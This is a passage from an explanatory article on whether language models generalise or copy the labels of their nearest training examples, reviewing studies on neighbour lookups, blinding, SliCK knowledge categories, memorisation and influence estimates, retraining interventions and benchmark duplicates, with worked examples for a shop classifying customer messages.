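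How the models compared with the lookup depended on how many of the eight neighbours agreed. When the most common label had only four votes, three of the models beat the lookup, Gemma3-27B by 3.6 points. This is a modest achievement, since 13 of the 19 datasets have only two labels and the lookup breaks four-four ties by distance alone. When five to seven neighbours agreed, every model made more harmful overrides than beneficial ones. Qwen3-8B trailed the lookup by 9.9 points on rows where five agreed. When all eight agreed, the models rarely overrode their label.

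Distance mattered mainly where the neighbours were evenly split. The researchers ranked the test rows in each dataset by their average distance to their neighbours and divided the ranking into five bands. On evenly split rows, Gemma3-27B led the lookup by 8.1 points in the closest band, all four models led in the middle band, and all four trailed by 1.6 to 9.8 points in the farthest band. Where five to seven neighbours agreed, the lookup beat the model in 58 of the 60 combinations of model, band and level of agreement.

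The models did worst where the neighbours were least informative, but they should have done best there if knowledge from pretraining had produced the gains. The gains therefore probably came from reading the neighbours more closely. The researchers also tried choosing neighbours with a general text embedding, which works poorly on tables. The lookup's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.9%, and Gemma3-12B's fell almost as much, from 84.2% to 68.5%. A model that knew much about these subjects should have lost less accuracy.

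The study probably understates what untuned models can add, because the prompt told them to infer the label from the examples and forbade reasoning, and the largest model had only 32 billion parameters. The study also did not test any of them without examples, so the results cannot show how much they already knew about each table.

### Where the model knows the task

Language models have more knowledge of ordinary text than of rows of measurements. Narnoli and Surdeanu gave three models the nearest labelled examples on six text datasets and compared them with two simple classifiers using the same examples: a lookup that took a majority vote, and a logistic regression fitted separately for each test text to the words of its neighbours. The table shows percentage accuracy with ten neighbours. The last column is Cohen's κ, which measures agreement between the labels from GPT-4o-mini and the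 lookup, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

| Dataset | Lookup | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 88 | 88 | 89 | 0.87 |
| News Category (topic) | 82 | 83 | 87 | 0.67 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 78 | 78 | 78 | 0.33 |
| AuTexTification (written by a person or a machine) | 59 | 58 | 58 | 0.09 |
| SST-2 (tone) | 72 | 73 | 92 | 0.44 |
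| SemEval-2019 (tone) | 46 | 56 | 70 | 0.30 |

On AuTexTification, the lookup and the language model have nearly the same accuracy, but their predictions agree barely more often than chance would predict. On AG News they agree on nearly everything, and both are right most of the time. The model is far more accurate than the lookup only on the two datasets about tone, presumably because it had already learned to recognise tone in pretraining.

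Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that a model with examples in its prompt behaves more like a nearest-neighbour vote than like a regression, but the evidence is thin. On samples of 50 texts per dataset, with ten examples in each prompt, GPT-4o-mini's average agreement (κ) was 0.49 with the nearest-neighbour vote and 0.48 with the regression.

The model and the lookup also agreed more on datasets where a human judge had rated the examples as more relevant. The correlation was 0.80 with 20 examples. With only six datasets, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

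Their explanation is that models fall back on what they already know when the examples are poor. They tested this by comparing the answers each model gave with ten poor examples to those it gave with none. If poor examples had no effect, the two sets of answers should match. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement (κ) was 0.98 on News Category but 0.13 on SemEval-2019. Only 7 of the 18 values are above 0.6, the usual threshold for substantial agreement, although the researchers describe the vast majority as reaching that level. Poor examples evidently do change a model's answers in many cases. The shop therefore can't work out what the untuned model knows from its answers with bad neighbours, and has to run it without any.

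### How much of the gain the neighbours' labels explain

Mishra and colleagues ran both untuned comparators and the lookup on political texts. Manifesto and CCC are the manifesto sentences and protest reports described earlier, and BFRS sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. In every run, the prompt included the codebook, which defines the labels. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, averaged across labels and weighted by how common each label is.

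| Predictor | Manifesto | BFRS | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no examples | 40.4 | 54.8 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no examples | 48.5 | 70.4 | 65.2 |
| Lookup | 51.5 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B with the lookup's neighbours | 55.1 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with the lookup's neighbours | 57.0 | 80.6 | 63.9 |

To estimate how much of the improvement the labels alone could supply, the researchers calculated

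$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{lookup}-\text{untuned without examples}}{\text{untuned with neighbours}-\text{untuned without examples}}$$

For Mistral-7B, the lookup recovered about 75% of the gain on Manifesto and about 90% on BFRS. The paper leaves out CCC because its gain was too small for a stable ratio. It concludes from these results that the gains from retrieval largely reflect the neighbours' labels.

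The conclusion is much weaker for the larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, for which the same calculation gives (51.5 − 48.5)/(57.0 − 48.5), or 35%, on Manifesto and 55% on BFRS. This model started with a higher score, and with the neighbours it beat their vote by a larger margin. The ratio compares total scores, so a high value does not show that the model and the lookup improved on the same texts.

Some of the gain did not depend on the examples resembling the input. On BFRS, randomly chosen examples raised Mistral-7B's score to 63.5, which was over a third of the gain it got from neighbours. On Manifesto, random examples did not help. With little extra work, the shop could add a run with random examples to separate the benefit of similar examples from the benefit of seeing any examples of the task.

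In the most direct test of whether models follow the neighbours' labels, the researchers swapped two common labels in the retrieved examples and left the texts unchanged. With only the examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B switched to the other label on 89% of the BFRS reports to which it had previously given one of the two. Adding the codebook, which contradicted the swapped labels, lowered this rate only to 79%, but on Manifesto it lowered the rate from 71% to 9%. So untuned models do follow the neighbours' labels, but how much depends on what other information they have.

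### What fine-tuning reinforced

To test what fine-tuning changes, researchers in the same study attached each definition in the codebook to a different label name. For instance, the description of a march might appear under "rally". A model that applies the written definitions should then answer "rally" for a march, while one that relies on the name, or on how people had labelled such texts before, should still answer "march".

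Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B gave the original label to 55.8% of the protest reports and followed the reassigned definition on 10.8%. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset's human labels using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. After fine-tuning, both models gave the original label more often on all three datasets, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Both followed the reassigned definitions less often on CCC, and the only reliable increase was 2.0 points, for Llama on Manifesto.

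Fine-tuning had strengthened the link between kinds of text and label names without making the models better at applying a written rule. This is unsurprising because training never rewarded the models for following a reassigned definition. The result doesn't show whether the models learned what the human coders meant by each label or copied labels from similar texts, because either would make them give the original labels more often. If the shop rewrites its definition of "returns", the change may have little effect on a model fine-tuned under the old definition.

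### Prompting with examples is not fine-tuning

Apart from that last experiment, the models in these three studies were not fine-tuned on the tasks. A prompted model can compare the neighbours in its prompt with the test item word by word, and its weights don't change. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights using thousands of examples, and the model then answers without seeing any of them. Its override rates and its agreement with the lookup could be quite different from those of a prompted model. Even if an untuned model follows swapped labels in its prompt, a fine-tuned one may not copy labels from its training set.

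The untuned model's score can still serve as a baseline for the fine-tuned one, and the same choice of items still works. A model has room to improve on the vote for messages whose neighbours disagree, while messages whose neighbours mostly agree show how often it fails to use good evidence.

The untuned model with neighbours is also a practical alternative to model B. If it scores 73% and B scores 70%, the shop has no evidence that training on the whole set helps more than putting a few items from it in the prompt. The shop may still prefer B because its prompts are shorter, which makes it cheaper to run.

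### Hiding what the model could recall

Another way to test how much a model relies on earlier knowledge is blinding, which means disguising the task so that the knowledge no longer applies. Busch and colleagues used blinding to test nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. The models predicted properties of molecules with zero, 60 or 1,000 examples in the prompt. Each molecule was written in SMILES, a text notation in which phenol, for example, is Oc1ccccc1.

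The researchers hid information in three ways. They replaced the name of the property with "molecular property" or "sample property". They multiplied the values by −1 and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. They also replaced each character of the SMILES notation with a different one, using the same substitutions throughout, which kept the structure but made it look unfamiliar. A model can still learn from the examples after all three changes, but anything it remembers is much less useful.

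The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with 1,000 examples. Each score is the correlation between predicted and true values, multiplied by 100. The last two rows show the best lookup for each property and the ridge regression on character counts, both described earlier.

| Name of the property | Values | Notation | Solubility | Lipophilicity | QM7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | original | original | 96 | 72 | 68 |
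| given | transformed | original | 96 | 57 | 71 |
| "molecular property" | original | original | 96 | 65 | 66 |
| "molecular property" | transformed | original | 96 | 53 | 75 |
| "sample property" | original | disguised | 93 | 42 | 65 |
| "sample property" | transformed | disguised | 93 | 35 | 71 |
| Lookup | | | 81 | 49 | 67 |
| Ridge regression | | | 89 | 40 | 90 |

On lipophilicity, the undisguised model beats the lookup by 23 points. Under full disguise it scores 14 points below the lookup, although the margin of error is wide (22 to 48), so the two could be nearly level. The undisguised model's lead evidently came from what it already knew about chemistry, not from the 1,000 examples. On solubility, the model still leads by 12 points under full disguise, so it must have learned something from the examples that the lookup's measure of similarity misses. This may be something simple, since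 counting characters works almost as well. On QM7, where the model apparently had little useful knowledge, the disguise made no clear difference.

The comparison puts the disguised model at a slight disadvantage, because the lookup measures similarity by structural fragments that chemists chose, while the model receives only meaningless characters. Some of the model's loss may also come from the difficulty of reading an unfamiliar notation.

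Besides knowing chemistry, the models might have memorised the datasets, so the researchers tested for this separately. They asked the models for values without giving any examples and counted the answers that matched the true value to three significant digits. The match rate was 0.2% to 0.3% on the three datasets, 0.1% on a dataset published after the models' training had ended, and 96% on atomic weights, which appear on many web pages. The models had therefore memorised little of the three datasets, though they may have remembered some values roughly.

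A weak disguise doesn't stop a strong model from recalling the data. The researchers also blinded a list of 45 boiling points from Wikipedia, many of which the models had memorised. To detect recall, they measured how often answers with the correct first digit also had the correct second digit, which happens about 10% of the time by chance.

| Disguise | Second digit also right |
|---|---|
| none | 87% |
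| property name hidden | 83% |
| values transformed | 52% |
| name hidden and values transformed | 27% |
| neutral name and disguised notation | 18% |
| all three | 13% |

Hiding the property's name made almost no difference, because the models could recognise boiling points from the examples. Transforming the values worked against the weaker models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still got the second digit right 79% of the time. It had apparently worked out the transformation from the examples and applied it to values it remembered. Today's models are stronger still, so the shop should assume that they will recognise the data if it uses only one method to hide it.

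A model's earlier knowledge can also worsen its results. In 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, 60 examples gave a worse result than none, though 1,000 examples usually reversed the drop. On QM7, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation rose from about 6 without disguise to about 44 with all three disguises. Busch and colleagues suggest that the model had misleading expectations about the property and that the disguises stopped it from using them. An untuned model can therefore score lower with neighbours than without them, even if the neighbours are useful.

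The shop could replace the four category names with arbitrary codes, and the product and courier names with invented ones, in both the training and test messages, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the model. It would also rebuild the lookup from the disguised messages, because changing their words changes their embeddings. If the model keeps its lead over the lookup, it did not need to recognise the original names. It could still be using its general knowledge of English, and the shop could not disguise the messages enough to prevent that without making them unreadable.

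### Facts the model knew and facts it did not

When a task depends on facts, a team can sort the training and test items by what the untuned model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues devised the usual method, called SliCK. They put each question to the untuned model many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and recorded its most probable answer as well as answers sampled according to their probabilities. They then used the results to sort the facts into four groups.

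| Group | Untuned model's most probable answer | Randomly drawn answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always right | not needed |
| Maybe known | sometimes right | not needed |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right |
| Unknown | never right | never right |

The researchers then fine-tuned a model on an equal mix of known and unknown facts. It learned to answer the training questions about known facts quickly and those about unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on other questions rose while the model was learning the known facts, then fell as it began to fit the unknown ones. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to expose what it already knows.

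Kaplan and colleagues used three measurements to separate what fine-tuning taught a model from what it already knew. Accuracy on known facts from the training set shows whether the model has learned the format of the task. Accuracy on unknown facts from the training set shows whether it has learned new ones. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set shows whether it has kept what it knew. A lookup stores all the training facts and would get them right, whether or not the model already knew them, so a fine-tuned model can beat it only on the third measurement.

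The shop can use how quickly the model learns each training message as a rough guide to what it already knew. If the model fits some messages only late in fine-tuning, their labels probably did not follow from anything it knew or could easily infer. Those labels may depend on warranty terms, or staff may have mislabelled the messages. The shop should check test messages close to these, because a wrong answer that matches the neighbour's label could have been copied from it.

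Fine-tuned models can also copy from their training data when a test question is beyond their knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) recounts earlier work in which fine-tuned models gave unfamiliar questions answers like those paired with unfamiliar training examples. It also describes an experiment in which the names a model had just learned as answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A lookup might miss both kinds of copying, because the test and training questions may have nothing in common except that the model can't answer them. If the shop suspects this, it can build a second lookup that searches only the training items in the same SliCK group as the test item.

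Fine-tuning can also hide knowledge. According to *PRISM* (2026), earlier studies found that training on poorly stored facts can lead a model to ignore clues about the specific subject and give a generic, plausible answer, even when the correct answer is stored. The generic answer may well match the most common label among the neighbours. If the untuned model answered correctly and the fine-tuned model gives the generic answer instead, the fact was already stored before fine-tuning.

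Long answers often mix known and unknown facts, so sorting whole training examples is too coarse. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) instead classifies each claim in a training answer as known or unknown to the model and adjusts the answer to match. It also reports that varying only the share of known claims in otherwise identical training data reproduced the effect on false statements. This is better evidence than comparing two datasets, which could also differ in difficulty or style.

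### Does fine-tuning only bring out what is there?

*Gradual Learning* (2024) describes a widely argued position, often called the elicitation view, that language models get their knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to extract and apply it. The paper also cites a finding that fine-tuned models mostly pick up the style of the training data. If the elicitation view is right, a fine-tuned model that beats the nearest-neighbour lookup does generalise, but it does so using knowledge from pretraining that the fine-tuning examples only taught it to apply.

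GPT-4o-mini's performance on SST-2 fits this view, and so do the slow learning of unknown facts and the Gene Ontology experiment, where the model improved mostly on identifiers it already partly knew.

Fine-tuning can add facts and local conventions, so the view is false as a general claim. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, a model learned nearly all the new facts it was trained on. Models have also learned random wrong labels and pairs of invented names, which could not have been in their pretraining data. Pretraining also could not have taught a model that this shop files warranty questions under "returns".

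Whether fine-tuning adds skills is harder to settle, because almost any success can be explained afterwards by saying the model already had the ability. Testing this explanation requires a standard fixed in advance. The shop could count an ability as present if the untuned model shows it with the best prompt found on the validation set. Sampling many answers and checking whether any is right works for gene identifiers but not for four categories, since a model guessing at random would almost certainly hit the right label at least once in 50 attempts. With few labels, the shop should record how often the right one comes up.

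Even a good prompt leaves many errors uncorrected. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on five datasets of abusive or hateful comments. Each model first classified the comments from the name of the task alone. The researchers then retested it on the comments it had misjudged, adding definitions, labelled examples or both to the prompt, some of them selected by a program that optimises prompts. This corrected only 34.8% of the errors, and 20.8% of those where the model had reported over 90% confidence. The additions also made some correct answers wrong, so adding the correct definition raised average accuracy by only about two points.

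In the same study, models whose own explanation of a concept was closer to the dataset's definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. Models that could reproduce the dataset's texts from memory did not tend to be more accurate. For the shop, this suggests asking the untuned model what it would count as a "returns" message and comparing the reply with the staff's definition. Any differences show what the model could still learn from fine-tuning.

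An untuned model that makes the same error with several good prompts may still have an ability that another prompt would bring out. But if it confidently files warranty questions under "billing" whatever the prompt, and the fine-tuned model files them correctly, the shop's labels very probably made the difference. The fine-tuned model could have learned the convention as a rule or copied the label from the nearest warranty questions, and comparing all four predictors would not show which.

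## Changing the training neighbours and training again

Model A and the lookup both label "You charged me for delivery twice" as "delivery", which is also the label of the nearest training message, "You delivered my order twice". A may have copied that label, or it may have learned the staff's habit of giving that label to anything about delivery. If it learned the habit, it would make the same mistake without that training message. Comparing A's predictions with the lookup's cannot separate these explanations, but retraining the model without the message could.

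### Removing, relabelling and duplicating

Before fine-tuning a fresh copy of the untuned model, the shop can remove a test message's neighbours, relabel them, or add more messages like them. If A copies from these neighbours, removing them should make "delivery" a less likely answer, and adding reworded copies should make it more likely. If A relies on a rule that many training messages support, none of these changes should affect its answer much.

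The shop should not relabel the neighbours with the correct label, "billing", because a new model that answers "billing" may have read the message properly this time. If the shop changes them to "returns" instead and the new model answers "returns", there is hardly any explanation except that the model followed its neighbours.

The lookup needs no retraining. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) describes a procedure that removes the nearest neighbour with the predicted label, counts the vote again, and repeats until the prediction changes. If removing four messages changes the lookup's prediction but not the retrained model's, the model did not depend on those four.

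One retraining run can cover many test messages. The shop might pick 50 mismatch messages to which A gives the neighbour's wrong label, and for each one remove the ten nearest training messages with that label, up to 500 in all. It also needs two kinds of control run, one with nothing removed and one with 500 random messages removed in the same mix of labels. It should repeat each kind with several random seeds. Suppose the retrained models give the neighbour's label on 88% of the 50 messages when nothing is removed, 86% after random removals and 46% after the neighbours are removed. Removing the neighbours rather than random messages then accounts for a drop of 40 points. Comparing only with A's original 100% would overstate the drop as 54 points, because the shop chose messages on which A happened to make this mistake.

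Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, ran this kind of test without such controls. They took 500 test pictures from each of two image collections, removed each picture's nearest training pictures and retrained the network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, about 20% of the predictions changed, but most of these changes probably came from differences between training runs. The figure was 21% after removing one neighbour and 19% after removing 20, and the network's average error on the test pictures fell, although losing useful neighbours should have raised it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at most 1% of predictions changed.

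A well-controlled effect shows that the neighbours caused the answer, but not how. If only ten training messages concern double charges, the model could learn a rule about them only from those ten, so removing them would hurt a model that learns rules as well as one that copies. The shop can look for the difference by checking how far the effect spreads. In both cases, the removal should change answers to messages that closely resemble the removed ones, but if the model had learned a rule, it should also change answers to messages that are worded quite differently but fall under the same rule.

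### Memorisation and influence

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, give exact definitions of the two quantities involved. Training involves chance, so the definitions compare probabilities over many runs. Let $P_{\text{with}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model trained on the full training set gives input $x$ the label $y$, and $P_{\text{without}}(y\mid x)$ the same probability when the training set lacks only item $i$. The memorisation of training item $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, is

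$$\text{mem}(i)=P_{\text{with}}(y_i\mid x_i)-P_{\text{without}}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The influence of training item $i$ on test item $j$ has the same form, but uses the test item's input $x'_j$ and correct label $y'_j$:

$$\text{infl}(i,j)=P_{\text{with}}(y'_j\mid x'_j)-P_{\text{without}}(y'_j\mid x'_j)$$

Suppose the shop trains 100 models with the message "You delivered my order twice" and 100 without it. Of the models trained with the message, 96 label it "delivery", compared with 36 of those trained without it. The message's memorisation is therefore 0.96 − 0.36 = 0.60. On the test message "You charged me for delivery twice", 20 of the models trained with the first message give the correct label, "billing", compared with 70 of those trained without it. The first message's influence on the test message is therefore 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50.

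A negative influence means that the training message did harm, but the harm could be a shift to any wrong label. To test for copying, the shop should also count how often the models answer "delivery". If 75 of the first hundred models give that answer and only 20 of the second hundred do, nearly all of the damage is a shift to the neighbour's label.

### The cost, and a cheaper estimate

Measuring every training item this way is infeasible, because getting a standard error of $\sigma$ for each of $n$ items takes about $n/\sigma^2$ training runs. With 5,000 training messages and a standard error of 0.1, that is 500,000 runs.

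Feldman and Zhang leave out many items at once. They train each model on a random 70% of the data, then compare, for each item, the models that included it with those that did not. The same models are used for every item, so the number needed is about $1/\sigma^2$ whatever the size of the training set. If the shop trained 400 models, each message would be in the training data for about 280 of them and missing for about 120, and the standard error would be at most 5.5 points. However, the estimate describes models trained on 70% of the data.

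They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 categories. They then looked for pairs in which a memorised training picture raised accuracy on a test picture of the same category by at least 15 points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of its 10,000 test pictures, and 774 of those test pictures appeared in only one pair. When the gain was above 40 points, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs.

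To confirm the estimates, they removed all the training pictures in these pairs and trained 100 new networks. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the 888 pictures account for nearly all of that drop. This is good evidence that many correct answers depended on one similar training picture. Label copying can help, since the neighbour in these pairs had the right label.

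The shop should decide which pairs to examine before it looks at the estimates. 5,000 training and 1,000 test messages make five million pairs, and with only 400 models, thousands of those pairs could pass a 15-point threshold by chance. Feldman and Zhang repeated their selection on CIFAR-100 with fresh sets of 2,000 models and selected about 82% of the pairs both times.

Retraining only the last layer of the trained network was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found only 38 clearly memorised training pictures, compared with 18,099. The rest of the network had already stored the pictures in its representation, so removing them from the last layer's training data did not remove their influence. The shop therefore has to restart each run from the untuned model.

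### Near-duplicates hide one another

Removing a single message can also fail to show its influence, because another message may have the same effect on the model. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this with GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They took 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and added 100 groups of five near-duplicates, whose answers differed by a word or part of a word. Then they trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the collection.

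Here a record's influence is how much including it in training lowers the model's loss on that record. The loss is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. Including a unique record lowered the loss by 1.41 on average, while including a record with near-duplicates lowered it by only 0.50. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates far better, with an average overlap score of 0.36, compared with 0.07 for unique records. A record's own influence therefore understates memorisation when the record has near-duplicates.

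The ratio of the largest influence on a record to the second-largest averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for those with near-duplicates, so a low ratio indicates a group of near-duplicates. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found the same effect in ordinary web text, where near-duplicates that an automatic cleaning step had missed were easy to find among the items with low memorisation. The shop should therefore remove whole groups of near-duplicates.

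The number of training texts that must be removed to change a prediction varies widely. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the smallest such set. In one case, it was a single text. The model had wrongly classified a film review as negative. The review praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot", and the model had copied the label of a negative training review that mentioned "sex psychology drugs and philosophy".

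For film reviews represented by BERT embeddings, the method proposed a set of training reviews to remove for 79% of test reviews, and retraining without that set changed the prediction for 72%. The proposed sets averaged 303 reviews, although removing a few dozen was often enough. For graded essays, the method succeeded on only 8%. All these tests used a logistic regression classifier, which is much easier to analyse than a fine-tuned network.

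### Changing what the neighbours teach

Relabelling training examples usually has a stronger effect than removing them, because it takes away evidence for one answer and adds evidence for another. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) adapts the search for a smallest set to relabelling, and estimates which training labels would have to change to flip a prediction.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared the two kinds of intervention on the same examples, to try to change how often language models decline to answer questions that have no known answer. They used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They estimated which fine-tuning examples most affected this behaviour and used these estimates to choose 2.5% of the training set. In separate runs, they deleted the chosen examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions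 and rewrote the responses. Every run started from the same model and used the same order of examples. They also repeated the interventions on randomly chosen examples.

Deleting or doubling the training neighbours had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the neighbours' responses to decline to answer made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to give an answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were clearly larger than those of rewriting random examples.

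If the shop removes a message's neighbours, retrains the model and gets the same answer, it shouldn't conclude that the model ignores those neighbours. The rest of the training set may be enough to produce that answer. If the shop relabels the neighbours instead and the answer changes to match, this shows that the model will follow them when they disagree with the rest of the data, but it doesn't prove that they caused the original answer. Removal and relabelling together are much more informative than either alone.

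### Estimating influence without retraining

Luo and colleagues chose their examples with influence functions, the standard way to estimate the effect of a training item from a single trained model:

$$I(i,j)=-\nabla L(z_j)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on item $z$, and its gradient $\nabla L(z)$ measures how that loss changes with each of the model's weights. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights move. The formula estimates how the loss on test item $j$ would change if item $i$ counted slightly more in training. It resembles the kernel from the weighted-vote account of fine-tuning, with a correction for curvature. But it describes a tiny change in how much an item counts, whereas removing or rewriting an item is a large change.

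A method that takes even less compute is to assume that the most similar training items had the most influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves training passages by similarity and calls the result "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways to rank training examples on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, general embeddings or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately well between methods of the same kind but little between methods of different kinds, where the level of agreement depended on the task but hardly on the model. A training message can therefore be the nearest by embedding but rank low by gradient. None of the 12 methods retrains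 the model, so the study can't show which ranking is right.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, does include retraining. In finding the training examples behind a factual answer, attribution methods did better than retrieval based on shared words or similar internal states, and removing the examples they found changed the models' factual predictions the most. In older versions of the task, simple retrieval had often worked better because the relevant examples shared words with the question. For the shop, this suggests two separate training runs, one without the nearest messages and one without those that an influence function ranks highest. If only the second removal changes the model's predictions, the model is using some similarity that the lookup doesn't measure.

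### A map of memorisation in translation data

Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) applied the leave-out method to translation in *Memorisation Cartography*. They used a million English sentences with translations into each of five languages, and trained 40 models on random halves of the data. They scored each sentence pair by the average probability that models trained on it give to its translation, and by the same average for models not trained on it. Plotting one score against the other gives a map, on which memorisation is the distance from the diagonal. Scores from the first 20 models correlated at 0.94 with those from the other 20, so the method can work with far fewer runs than Feldman and Zhang used.

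Word-for-word translations score high both with and without training on them. An English sentence about leaving empty rows and columns around some values scored 0.85 with training and 0.55 without. Another pair scored 0.80 with training and 0.22 without. Its English sentence mentions a "little adventure" in Alaska, but the Dutch version says only that "we were in Alaska". Models could learn that omission from training but were unlikely to guess it. Memorisation also tended to be higher for rare words and long sentences.

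Clearly wrong translations mostly scored low on both measures, even after 100 passes through the data, whereas the text classifiers described earlier learned random wrong labels almost perfectly. This is probably because the model has to store a whole sentence to learn a wrong translation, but only one choice among a few to learn a wrong label. A shop that fine-tunes a model to write replies may therefore find that it memorises bad examples less than a fine-tuned classifier would.

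The memorisation scores in the map can also be approximated with little compute. A small neural network predicted them with a correlation of about 0.7, using only surface features of a sentence pair, such as its length and the rarity of its words. It was trained only on English–German pairs but also worked on the other four languages. Adding measurements from one ordinary training run improved its predictions. The shop could use such a predictor to find which training messages its model has probably memorised, but not which test messages they affect.

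Dankers and colleagues removed different regions of the map and retrained the models. Translation quality generally suffered most when they removed the highly memorised pairs. But when they inserted a stray word into sentences from the training data, the models were more likely to produce a translation unrelated to the source if the sentence was highly memorised.

### Adding duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues used the third intervention, adding items, in their experiments on semantic duplicates. They split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items. Then they tested it on the original items of both halves and on a related control benchmark. The training answers included worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5.

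MuSR's murder mysteries each have two suspects and an underlying tree of clues. The researchers made semantic duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing branches that did not affect the solution. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house. Its duplicates had reworded or reordered clues, or new subject matter, such as shapes in place of colours. MBPP consists of tasks that require writing short Python programs, and its duplicates had reworded tasks and different working solutions. Another set of runs used the non-duplicate training texts whose embeddings were closest to the benchmark. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

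| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | semantic, same tree | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | semantic, all optional branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | similar non-duplicates (two sets) | – | 68.6, 65.3 | 25.1, 26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
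| | exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | semantic, reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | semantic, all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The results differ across the three benchmarks. On MuSR, either kind of duplicate produced the gain of about 20 points mentioned earlier. On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates raised scores, more so on the seen half, but semantic duplicates had no effect or lowered them. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes moved the puzzles and their solutions too far from the originals. On MBPP, exact duplicates helped almost only with the seen items, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates gave a smaller gain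 on both halves and raised the control, HumanEval, by 12 points. The 7-point gain on unseen MBPP items is only about twice the standard error of either score, so it could be noise.

The controls have two weaknesses. Scores on TrueDetective were near chance (28%, where guessing gives about 24%), and ARC-Challenge tests science questions, which have little to do with grid puzzles. Many of the "unseen" items were also not new to Olmo 3, because its own training data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic and semantic duplicates of every MBPP item.

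The comparison with similar non-duplicates is also weaker than it looks on MuSR, because the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none resembled a MuSR problem. It shows that training on loosely related text didn't help, but it doesn't test close neighbours that lack the same solution.

### Duplicates at realistic rates

Training data rarely contains benchmark items in such high concentrations, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated how often semantic duplicates occur naturally. In Olmo 3's data, about 4 in 10,000 training examples were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. In other runs, the 500 replacements were exact copies. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ten passes through the data.

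| Model | Half | No duplicates | Exact | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | seen | 52.5 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| | unseen | 51.0 | 51.2 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | seen | 60.4 | 99.2 | 73.6 |
| | unseen | 59.0 | 65.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | seen | 62.3 | 100.0 | 77.6 |
| | unseen | 63.3 | 75.0 | 74.7 |

In all three models, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points. Only Qwen's developers can inspect its pretraining data, but any earlier exposure would affect the runs with and without duplicates alike. The Olmo result is the least certain. Halfway through training, the two runs were equally accurate on unseen items, and part of the final gap arose because accuracy without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, about what guessing between two suspects would give.

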